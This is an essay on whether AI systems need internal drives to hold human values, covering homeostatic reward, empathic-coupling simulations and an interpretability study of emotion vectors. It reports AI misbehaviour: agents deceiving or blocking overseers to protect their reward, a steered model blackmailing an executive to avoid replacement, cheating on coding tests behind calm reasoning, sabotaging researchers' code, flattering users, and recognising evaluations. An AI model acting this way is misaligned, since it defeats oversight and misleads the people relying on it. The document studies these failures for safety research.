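Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems may well be reinforcement learning agents, but he doesn't think they have explained how to make such systems safe. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would give a very capable agent good motives. He made much the same complaint about LeCun's intrinsic cost in 2023.

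He also worries that an agent that learns from feedback to seek high ratings has a reason to get them by any means that works, including flattery, deception and pressure. If it understands that people will change its reward function when they are unhappy, it also has a reason to hide whatever would make them unhappy, or to stop them from making the change. A weak agent can't do much of this, so training on feedback may look successful until the agent becomes more capable.

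Silver and Sutton partly reply that people could adjust a bad reward in response to signs of concern, long before a machine had turned the world's resources into paperclips. People already do this with one another. A manager who rewards staff for the number of calls they answer will change the target if the staff start hanging up early. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

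The reply is convincing when problems appear gradually and people can see them, and it would probably work for the lonely owner. It does not answer Byrnes's point about an agent that can foresee the correction, because call-centre staff can't usually deceive every manager. Managers also rely on motives that the targets did not create, since most staff have some concern for the callers anyway.

Another possible reply is to make the robot uncertain about its own goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot gets more reward by finding out what the person wants, so it has a reason to ask before it touches the tea. This is a better starting point than a fixed heart-rate target. But the robot still needs a correct account of how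 the man's words and actions reflect his wishes, and the designers have made his reward the robot's own by definition. Byrnes says the problem of how to build such a shared reward into a learning system remains unsolved.

### What interaction can teach

Interaction still matters because a robot that acts can learn causes that a recording leaves unclear. If the man drinks more coffee on stressful days, for example, the robot might not be able to tell from a log whether coffee or stress raised his heart rate. With his permission, it could serve him decaffeinated coffee on randomly chosen days. If his heart rate is lower on those days, caffeine was at least part of the cause.

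A robot can also test guesses about what people want. If it isn't sure whether a guest drinks from thirst or politeness, it can leave a glass within reach, say nothing, and see whether the guest drinks. Or it can ask, then compare the answer with what the guest does next. A model that only reads or watches depends on someone else having already tried this and recorded the result.

Corrections help with skills too. A robot that learns only by imitation will sometimes make a small mistake and end up in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where it is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that the total error can grow with the square of a task's length, so a task ten times as long could produce up to a hundred times as much error. If people correct the robot in the situations it gets into, the total error can grow roughly in proportion to the length instead.

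Corrections also give a robot information about people's values, because people often discover what they care about only when a robot gets it wrong. A woman might never think to say that her late husband's mug should stay on the draining board until a robot puts it away. She can then correct the robot in a sentence, which gives it information about her that no general collection of text or video contained.

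But a robot rewarded for selling her products could learn the same thing from that conversation and use it to offer her a memorial photo book.

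## What changes when an artificial agent has internal states to regulate?

Most of the rewards described so far measured something outside the machine, such as a man's heart rate or satisfaction. An engineer could also base the reward on the machine's own condition, which is closer to how hunger and thirst work in animals.

An artificial agent needs more than internal sensors to have something like hunger. A delivery robot with a battery gauge, for example, must also lose reward as its battery runs down. Researchers who want machines to have internal states disagree about where this link between internal state and reward comes from in living things.

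### Signals that a body has to control

Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, which is interacting with the outside world, from internal embodiment, which is continuously tracking and regulating one's own internal state. They think AI research has concentrated on the external kind. Their paper appeared in *Neuron* on 1 April 2026, after a 2025 preprint, according to McNulty's *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (2026).

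They regard interoception as more than an extra modality because survival depends on homeostasis, the keeping of internal variables near certain values, or set points. They say it differs from sight in how the brain handles a wrong prediction. If the brain predicts a cup on the table and the eyes see none, it can drop the prediction. But if it predicts a body temperature of 37°C and the body's sensors measure 36°C, it keeps the prediction and makes the body shiver until the two match.

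*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) adds that the brain infers hunger, fatigue and pain as explanations of many bodily signals, rather than reading them directly from a sensor. It may do the same for more abstract needs, such as a place in a social hierarchy. An organism has to predict what will happen and also judge whether that outcome helps or harms its internal state.

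Kadambi and colleagues suggest giving models lasting internal variables that track things like uncertainty, processing load and confidence, according to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*. They do not want engineers to copy human biology. One of them, the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni, argues that without internal consequences a system has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident mistakes.

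A record of uncertainty would be useful, but the system also needs a rule for acting on it, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. If a model loses reward whenever its uncertainty is high, it could learn to look things up, as its developers want. It could also learn to avoid hard questions, or to register less uncertainty than it should.

Kadambi and colleagues also suggest training models on datasets that include simulated signals from inside the body. That alone would treat interoception as one more modality to predict, which they say it is not. Their suggestion that internal variables should alter the model's rewards is more promising. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) similarly describes a reward function tied directly to changes in internal state, as in a robot that adapts its movements to its remaining power. It offers this as a concept to build on, not a design ready for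 use.

### Innate circuits and learned concepts

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's proposal, starts from reward instead of bodily signals. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and acquires all its knowledge during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. One of its main jobs is to supply innate drives, much as a programmer supplies a reward function.

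Hunger is his clearest example. His earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that responds to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

Byrnes's Steering Subsystem can also attach value to things outside the body. The sight of a spider can be unpleasant even when the viewer's temperature and blood sugar are normal. On this view, value comes from the innate circuit, whatever the source of the signal, so an engineer could in principle connect such a circuit to a camera as easily as to a battery gauge.

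The difficulty is connecting innate circuits to learned concepts. Genes can connect a hunger circuit to a sensor in the body. But if an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, you feel stung, even though you had to learn your concepts of that person, politics and insults. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will represent those concepts. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, and LeCun's design left the same problem open.

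Young geese may show how genes can make an animal value something without describing it in detail. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like and, while active, trains another circuit to recognise the detailed appearance of whatever is in view. The training stops after those few hours. The trained circuit has a fixed connection to the Steering Subsystem, which can then reward the gosling for staying close to the object. Byrnes offers this as a plausible explanation and doesn't claim to have established it.

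For human feelings about other people, Byrnes proposes a more elaborate mechanism:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means "thinking of a conspecific", a member of one's own species.
2. Circuits that he calls short-term predictors take activity in the cortex as input and learn to predict an innate reaction. Someone who has been alarmed by spiders can then feel the same alarm on merely hearing that there is one behind them.
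3. The Steering Subsystem directs attention and controls when the predictors learn. A spider seizes attention, so the alarm becomes linked to spiders and not to whatever the person was daydreaming about.
4. Some predictors learn from the person's own feelings, for example which patterns in the cortex go with being in pain. When the "conspecific" signal comes on, attention leaves the person's own body for a fraction of a second. Any pattern for pain that is active at that moment probably concerns the other person, so the Steering Subsystem can treat it as a sign of that person's pain.

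Byrnes calls the last step a "transient empathetic simulation". Someone who sees a man punched in the stomach may wince, because the patterns for "his stomach" and "my stomach" overlap.

In Byrnes's scheme, whether this leads to kindness depends on a further circuit, which combines the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure with a measure of how much that person is a friend or an enemy. A friend's pain then feels bad, which leads to compassion, while an enemy's pain feels good, which leads to spite. So two people who recognise the same suffering equally well can have opposite motives.

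Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the first two steps, and fairly confident about the later steps. He describes the circuit for compassion and spite as speculative. He believes in transient empathetic simulation partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts, which is rather weak evidence. He also cites experiments in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards the trapped rats. He admits that a simpler mechanism could explain such behaviour, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

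An engineer who wanted to connect a reward to a language model's concept of pain would face a similar problem, because the patterns inside the model are unlabeled. But the engineer can examine those patterns directly, which genes can't do. Chlapanis and colleagues have found features in small models that correspond roughly to emotion and internal states.

### Drive as a distance from set points

Neither account gives the value of a drink at a particular moment. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supply a formula for it. They describe the body at time t by a list of variables H(t) = (h₁, h₂, …, h_N), such as temperature, blood sugar and the concentration of the blood. Each variable has a set point, h₁*, h₂* and so on. They use "drive" for a single number, D, that measures how far the body is from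 all its set points together:

D(t) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance. Reward is the amount by which drive falls from one moment to the next:

r = D(t) − D(t+1).

Suppose water is the only variable, n is 4 and m is 2, so D is the water deficit squared. Someone with a deficit of 3 units then takes four one-unit sips.

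| Sip | Deficit before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 2 | 9 → 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 → −1 | 0 → 1 | −1 |

The water is the same every time, but its value falls with each sip and then becomes negative. Volunteers in a study by Becker and colleagues also liked the same water less as they drank, although their ratings weren't a test of this formula.

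The formula also makes a strong need lower the value of satisfying another. With the same n and m, reducing a water deficit from 2 to 1 gives a reward of 3 if the person has no food deficit, but only about 1.5 if the person also has a food deficit of 2. Keramati and Gutkin choose n and m partly to reproduce this effect. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to animals' appetite for salt.

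Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it discounts the future. One can see why by adding up the rewards. If γ is the discount factor, the total is

D(0) − (1 − γ) × [D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …].

The agent can't change its starting drive, D(0), so it can increase the total only by reducing the later drives in the brackets.

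Without discounting, γ is 1 and everything after D(0) disappears from this formula, so the agent's total reward depends only on its starting and final drive. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 4 to 0 and stays there, while another's rises from 4 to 9, stays at 9 for a step, and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both earn 4, although the second animal nearly starved. With γ at 0.9, the first still earns 4 and the second earns about 2.3. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

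Under the formula, an agent rewarded for relief behaves the same way as one penalised at every moment for being in deficit, if the penalty is (1 − γ) times the drive. This is because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping. Watching an animal drink therefore can't show whether it drinks for the relief or to escape a continuing discomfort.

Learning from changes in drive can also make an agent act before it has any deficit. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, because warming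 up at the cue kept its temperature nearer the set point over the following day.

A designer has to choose a machine's set points, whereas evolution has fixed most of them in animals. The mathematics doesn't require the designer to include a set point for anyone else's state.

### When an agent shares its food

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested what happens when the internal states an agent regulates include another agent's. They based their simulation on an experiment in which two capuchin monkeys sit on opposite sides of a mesh and the one with food can share it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) is a fuller version of the same work.

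The first simulated world is extremely simple. Each of two agents has an energy level that is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 10% at each step, and stays low until the agent eats. Only one agent has food, and it has only two actions, which are to eat and to pass the food to its partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 0.05 for high energy and 3 for low energy, and reward the agent for reducing it. They compared four versions of the agent with the food:

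- One regulated only its own energy and had no information about its partner.
- One could also observe its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy.
- One could not observe its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive counted as part of its own. They call this affective empathy.
- One had both the information and the shared drive.

Making another agent's internal deficit count as part of one's own is called homeostatic coupling. In symbols, the agent's drive becomes

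D = D_self + w × D_partner, with w = 0.5.

The agents without coupling rarely passed any food, whether or not they could observe their partner, and their runs stayed short no matter how long they trained. The agents with coupling learned to keep both themselves and their partners fed, and their runs, which were capped at 2,000 steps, became long. The agent that had coupling but couldn't observe its partner passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. The agent that had coupling and could observe its partner passed food more selectively, when its partner's energy was low.

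One can check the choice by hand. When the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing the food reduces the partner's drive by about 2.94, and coupling adds half of that, 1.47, to the agent's reward. Passing also carries a 10% risk that the agent's own energy will go low, which reduces its expected reward by 0.29. The expected reward for passing is therefore about 1.18 in that step, while the reward for eating is zero because the agent is already full. Without coupling, passing would only bring the expected loss of 0.29.

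Observation alone fails because, as Yoshida and Man show from the rules of this world, eating is always the best action for an agent that regulates only itself. More information about the partner can't change that. The result shows that an agent could predict another's need without having any motive to meet it. It doesn't show that agents never help without coupling, since an agent can also help in exchange for something, as a baker feeds people for money.

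The result was the same in two larger worlds. In one, the partner is stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other, so the agent has to fetch food and carry it across. In the other, both agents move freely in two dimensions. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move and depends on the other for food, and a rare accident can leave either agent in this state. Agents with coupling learned to collect food and bring it to a stranded partner. Agents without coupling did not, even though a purely selfish agent might have some reason to help, because it may need rescuing later.

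Yoshida and Man describe their agents as vulnerable, meaning that an agent in a poor internal state is less able to restore it. This is clearest in the two-dimensional world, where a hungry agent can lose the ability to look for food. In the simplest world, an agent with low energy can still choose either action.

### Learning to read another agent's state

In those experiments, the simulation gave each coupled agent its partner's true drive. No one has such direct access to another person's hunger, so Yoshida and Man also tried a version where the agent has to infer it:

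1. A fixed formula turns each agent's internal state into an outward expression, which is a list of five numbers. Both agents have the same formula.
2. The agent observes its own expression and its own internal state together, and trains a small network, called a decoder, to work out the state from the expression.
3. It applies the decoder to its partner's expression.
4. The inferred state goes into the coupled drive, as extra information for choosing actions, or both.

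The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average in the world with five positions.

| What the agent had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Partner's decoded state, no coupling | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and partner's expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and partner's decoded state | 2,812 | 1,182 |

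A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the agents without coupling were hardly feeding it. Coupling helped even when the decoder was untrained and its output was essentially arbitrary, though these results varied widely. Yoshida and Man did not expect this benefit and say it needs further study.

The decoder also lets an agent use its own internal states as examples of what an expression means. People do something similar when they assume that a guest drinks for the same reasons they would. But the method works here because both agents express the same state in the same way and neither can hide its state. Barrett and colleagues' review suggests that human faces are much less reliable signs of what someone feels. A machine's own states would also be a poor guide to human ones unless its expressions resembled ours, so it would probably have to learn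 from people's reports of how they feel.

### How much weight is enough?

A small example shows what a coupling weight does. Let an agent's drive be its own deficit squared plus λ (lambda) times its partner's deficit squared:

D = (own deficit)² + λ × (partner's deficit)².

The agent has a deficit of 2, and its partner has a deficit of 6. The agent holds one portion of food, which reduces a deficit by 2. At the start, D is 4 + 36λ.

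If the agent eats, its own deficit falls to 0 and D becomes 36λ, so it earns 4. If it passes the food, its partner's deficit falls to 4 and D becomes 4 + 16λ, so it earns 20λ. Passing therefore earns more when λ is greater than 0.2.

| λ | Reward for eating | Reward for passing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | Eats |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | Eats |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6 | Passes |

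An agent with λ at 0 may correctly predict that passing would reduce its partner's squared deficit by 20, but it gives that reduction a weight of zero.

The threshold also depends on how hungry the agent and its partner are. With λ at 0.3, an agent that looks one step ahead passes the first portion. Its partner's deficit is now 4, so passing the second portion would earn 3.6, less than the agent would get from eating it, and the agent eats it. It then passes the next two because it no longer needs food. If the agent had also started with a deficit of 6, eating the first portion would have earned 20, and it would have passed that portion only if λ was above 1.

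Coupling also depends on accurate information. If the agent with λ at 0.3 wrongly believes its partner's deficit is 2, it expects to earn only 1.2 by passing, so it eats. If λ is negative, the agent gains from its partner's hunger. With λ at −0.3, taking a portion from the partner would raise the partner's deficit from 6 to 8 and earn the agent 8.4. Changing the sign of λ is a crude version of Byrnes's switch between friend and enemy.

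### Breaking the connection on purpose

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) rebuilt the food-sharing experiment with a simpler agent that is easier to inspect. The agent doesn't learn. It predicts how possible sequences of actions would affect its own internal variables and picks the sequence with the best score. These variables include what Sanyal calls valence and arousal, which depend on how far the agent's energy is below its set point. Coupling adds λ times the partner's energy shortfall to the agent's own.

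In a world with a single choice, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91. If it eats, it ends at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. If it passes, they end at 0.54 and 0.44, so helping leaves the agent with 0.25 less energy than eating would.

Another world is a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. With coupling, the agent fetches the food, walks back past the hazard and gives it to its partner at the ninth step. Without coupling, even if the agent can observe its partner's energy, it eats the food and stands idle while its partner declines.

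Sanyal then tested what the coupling did. The agent kept helping after a sham lesion, which left the coupling intact. It stopped helping completely, in both worlds, when Sanyal switched the coupling off or fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The result with the incorrect value suggests that the agent was responding to its partner's need and not simply to having an extra number in its calculations. The planner and the available actions were the same throughout, so the coupling must have made the difference.

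Observation alone could not have produced helping in this design because, as Sanyal points out, information about the partner cannot affect the agent's score when λ is 0. The lesions confirm which part of this program causes helping, but they are little evidence about whether observation could lead to helping in a richer agent.

Coupling also failed when it was harder for the agents to keep up their energy. Sanyal varied the metabolic load, meaning how much energy the agents use to exist and move and how much they get from food. The agent in the corridor helped at every coupling weight tested from 0.25 to 1 when the load was low, but at none of them when it was medium or high. Runs lasted 18 steps and the agent planned only ten steps ahead, so a stronger coupling or a longer plan might have rescued the partner. The example with λ also showed that a hungrier agent needs a stronger coupling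 before it will share. A machine with needs of its own might therefore be least helpful during a shortage, when people most need help.

### Is coupling just a reward for helping?

These experiments invite an obvious objection, which is that the designers wrote concern for the partner into the agent and then found it there. For Yoshida and Man's agents, one can confirm this with a line of algebra. Putting the coupled drive into the formula for reward gives

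r = (fall in own drive) + w × (fall in partner's drive).

The last term is an explicit reward for helping. An engineer could add it to any learning agent without using the idea of homeostasis, and the agent would behave identically. Yoshida and Man describe the coupling as a term in the individual's reward function, and they conclude that because this coupling is necessary, agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis.

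Sanyal replies that coupling is more than a renamed reward for helping, at least in the later model. The partner's state first changes the agent's own internal variables, so the planner's score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. This describes the program accurately, but the distinction is small. The partner's welfare still enters the score through the coupled distress, one of the score's four quantities, which includes λ times the partner's distress.

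Coupling avoids a mistake that a poorly designed reward could cause. An agent that earned a flat five points for every portion it passed would keep passing food to a partner that was already full. With a coupled drive, overfeeding takes the partner past its set point and reduces the agent's reward. But this advantage comes from measuring the partner's need, and an explicit reward could use the same measurement.

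A more revealing test would remove the agent's own needs and keep only the reward for meeting its partner's. In the example with λ, such an agent would share at any positive weight, because it would have no hunger of its own. Yoshida and Man don't report this comparison, and neither does Sanyal. McDuff and Kapoor came fairly close with a simulated car that learned to keep a driver's predicted pulse calm but had no pulse of its own.

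Needs of its own may still help an agent interpret others, as in the experiment with the decoder. They may also matter if, as Kadambi and colleagues believe, feelings and empathy in living things grow out of regulating a body. But the simulations give some reason to doubt that regulation alone would make machines safer. The agents without coupling had internal states and a reason to keep them within limits, but they still let their partners starve.

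An agent that has to infer its partner's state could also reduce its coupled drive without helping, for example by looking away or by changing the partner's expression. The simulated agents had no action that would let them do this. Byrnes mentions that people whose compassion is exhausted may similarly shut out someone who is suffering.

The experiments are also limited by their small scale. In the simplest world, Yoshida and Man trained networks with 16 units per layer for 25,000 steps. The two-dimensional world needed only 64 units, though training took 20 million steps. Each agent had one bodily variable and chose between a handful of actions. These results don't show how strong a coupling should be when there are millions of people with many conflicting needs.

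### Have large models been given internal states?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind with a large multimodal model. Kadambi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that internal embodiment in the biological sense had not yet been applied to such models, and UCLA Health said the same when the journal version appeared in April 2026.

Some experiments with language models look similar. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 into a simulated grid with scattered energy sources. Moving uses two units of energy and staying still uses one. An agent whose energy reaches zero dies and disappears from the simulation. The models received a description of their surroundings and the available actions, but no instruction to survive.

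*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gave agents simulated hormones. When an agent's "cortisol" passed a threshold, for example, the text describing its situation would include the line "I feel a strong sense of guilt", along with an impulse to put things right. High "endorphin" added a sentence about satisfaction and connection to the group.

In both experiments, the model received its internal state as text. Language models have learned from many stories how hungry or guilty people behave, so they can continue such a story even when no reward depends on the outcome. If high cortisol came with the sentence "I feel calm", a language model would probably act calmly. But renaming energy "debt" in Yoshida and Man's program would not change the agent's behavior, because the agent learns from the numbers.

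A closer equivalent would train a large model with a reward based on how much a coupled drive falls. The basic method exists, since developers already use reinforcement learning on language models, though giving a powerful system its own needs could be dangerous. Training might be expensive if a large model needed anything like 20 million steps, but a model that already understands food and hunger could learn faster than a network trained from scratch.

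Kadambi and colleagues propose tests for models with internal states. In one, a model would have to rest or look for food as its simulated energy and temperature changed, even when this interfered with its task. In another, researchers would see whether models that affect one another's internal states share resources with a model in distress. An ordinary language model might do well on both by playing the part of a tired or generous character. To rule that out, researchers could train two copies of a model with opposite coupling weights, give them the same written description of a hungry partner, and see whether one shares its food while the other keeps it.

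## Must a system share human drives to act on human values?

An agent with no needs of its own would still share its food if its designers rewarded it for feeding its partner. Sentimentalist philosophers, who hold that moral judgement comes from feeling, would doubt that such an agent valued its partner's welfare. Their view supports an argument that machines would need drives like ours.

### The argument from feeling

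David Hume gave the core of it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that moral judgements move people to act and that reason alone never does, so moral judgements cannot come from reason alone. Reasoning can tell a man that the village well is poisoned, but he will warn his neighbours only if he minds whether they die. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

1. To hold a value, as opposed to knowing that other people hold it, is to feel approval or disapproval.
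2. These feelings depend on drives.
3. A system without drives therefore lacks the feelings. It can describe human values but has no reason of its own to follow them.
4. Only drives much like human ones would give a system reasons to follow human values in particular.
5. So a system must share human drives to act on human values.

Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) gives a modern version of the first two premises. He suggests that a human value is a concept that sums up situations in which a person has received rewards, and that those rewards make the concept feel good or bad to that person. Friendship, for example, would feel good because time with friends has brought comfort and laughter.

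Sotala relies partly on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people say at once that this was wrong, then give reasons the story has already ruled out, such as birth defects. Haidt compares these instant verdicts to judgements of beauty and credits the idea to the Scottish philosophers of Hume's time. These responses are good evidence that reasons often come after the verdict, but weaker evidence that a feeling produced it, since people could also be applying a rule they learned long ago. Sotala admits that his account leaves out less emotional kinds of moral reasoning.

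Immanuel Kant and later rationalists reject premise 1. They hold that someone can work out that lying is wrong and refuse to lie for that reason, whatever they feel. If so, a machine that reasoned well enough would not need feelings to do the same. People with psychopathic traits are a difficulty for this view because they often seem to know right from wrong without caring much, although a rationalist can reply that their reasoning must be faulty somewhere.

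One can also accept that feelings begin with drives but deny that they continue to depend on those drives. In Sotala's scheme, some values lose their appeal when the original reward stops, but others survive. A woman who took up the piano to please her father may still love it after his death. If values can outlast their source, premise 2 holds for how people acquire values but may not hold for how they keep them.

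Language models give reason to doubt premise 3, because they have no bodily needs and often behave considerately anyway. Other critics dispute premise 4. They agree that a machine needs some built-in source of motivation but see no reason for it to be a human one.

### Considerate behaviour from imitation

An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so tracking emotions helps a language model predict text. After pretraining, developers train the model to write the lines of one character, a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

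The study behind that summary looked for such emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, worked as follows:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who felt that emotion.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity for each emotion. Subtracting the average across all the emotions left a pattern specific to each one, which they call an emotion vector.
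3. They removed the parts of each vector that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.
4. They measured how active the vectors were in new situations. When a user claimed to have taken a certain dose of Tylenol for back pain, for example, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, though only the number had changed.
5. They added a vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. This is called steering.

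To test the model's preferences, the researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering the model with "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

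The effects on misconduct were larger. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than any correct program could, but a shortcut that fails on ordinary lists will pass the tests. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or used the shortcut.

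| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the released one recognises the test too often to attempt blackmail. Steering may also push a model into states it would rarely reach on its own. But the vectors clearly affect the model's behaviour as well as tracking the mood of a text. When the researchers made the model more "desperate" in the programming task, it cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm, so that reasoning would have given a reader no warning.

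Steering the model towards the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and steering it away from them made it harsher. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and faulty memory, but when steered towards "loving", it called his ability a profound gift.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and say that the patterns do not imply any feeling. The model uses the same vectors for the emotions of a user, a character in a story and the assistant, and the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no lasting internal mood, although the model can keep track of one using earlier parts of the conversation. They expect that the model also represents hunger and fatigue, which it has no need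 to relieve.

So something in the model plays part of the role that sentimentalists assign to feeling, since it changes what the model prefers and does. A defender of premise 3 can reply that nothing goes well or badly for Claude as a result, and that Claude has only copied its reactions from people for whom things do go well or badly. This may well be correct, but it no longer gives a reason to expect inconsiderate behaviour, unless copied reactions are also less reliable than the originals.

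### Will imitated kindness last?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) concedes that Claude's seeming basically nice is some reason for optimism, but he expects future AI of a different type to be badly misaligned unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. He reasons that brains get all their competent behaviour from reinforcement learning, whereas today's language models get theirs largely from imitation. A model trained on enough polite letters will write polite letters, but a child who hears polite people copies them only if she wants to, perhaps because she admires them. Byrnes traces that wish to her social drives.

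On this view, the model has copied kind behaviour without acquiring what produces it in people. Similarly, a network trained to copy the moves of a strong game-playing program will play about as well as the program did when it was copied, but it won't have acquired the process by which the program kept improving. If future systems get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, their kindness will have to come from the reward function too.

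A standard result shows how quickly training on rewards could wear imitated kindness away. Developers often reward a model for good answers while penalising it for moving too far from the model that learned by imitation. If p₀ is the probability that the imitating model gives an answer, r is the reward for that answer, and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

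p₀ × exp(r/β).

Suppose an AI sales assistant that learned from honest staff gives an honest answer 95% of the time and a misleading one 5% of the time. The misleading answer sells more, so it earns one extra point of reward.

| Penalty β | Honest answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |

Most of the honesty survives under a strong penalty, but almost none does under a weak one. If the honest answer earned the extra point instead, honesty would rise above 99.9% under the same weak penalty. Heavy reinforcement learning therefore endangers imitated kindness only where unkindness earns more reward, and the disagreement is largely about how often that would happen.

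Several findings support Byrnes. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others in which models learned to cheat in real coding environments used for training. The models went on to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage work, including the researchers' own code. Models also seem to tell users what they want to hear partly because they are trained on human feedback, and OpenAI once withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after widespread complaints of flattery.

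Evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 points the other way. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after the training that followed pretraining, and found that its emotional reactions stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. They became gloomier, more reflective and less exuberant. The model's preferences among activities also changed little, except that it liked harmful activities less. The further training therefore kept most of what the model had learned by imitation and removed some of the worst of it. But developers had designed that training partly to produce a considerate assistant, so it is a poor test of what happens when reward and kindness conflict.

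Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and rebut six arguments to the contrary. They defend imitation itself, whereas Byrnes worries about systems that have gone beyond it. A reader of a related dialogue, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), asks whether a system could learn by imitation the process people use to invent things, without becoming ruthless. If it could, developers might need less reinforcement learning. In the dialogue, an optimist objects that there is no evidence for the pessimistic view, and the reply largely grants that neither side has direct evidence.

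### The trouble with human drives

If an AI's imitated kindness might not last, developers could try to give it the drives that make people kind. But human drives also produce much of what makes people dangerous. In Byrnes's account, the circuit that makes a friend's pleasure rewarding also makes it rewarding when the friend is pleased with you. He calls these effects Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The desire for approval helps explain why people keep promises and take pride in being honest, but it also leads them to seek credit, avoid blame and compete for status. A similar mechanism produces spite towards enemies.

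Self-preservation is also hard to leave out. Nearly any agent with a goal has a reason to keep running, even if it has no bodily needs, because it can't achieve much after someone switches it off. A system that imitates people can also copy their fear of death. When Sofroniew and colleagues made their early version of Claude more desperate, it described blackmail as its "only chance to survive", even though it had no body.

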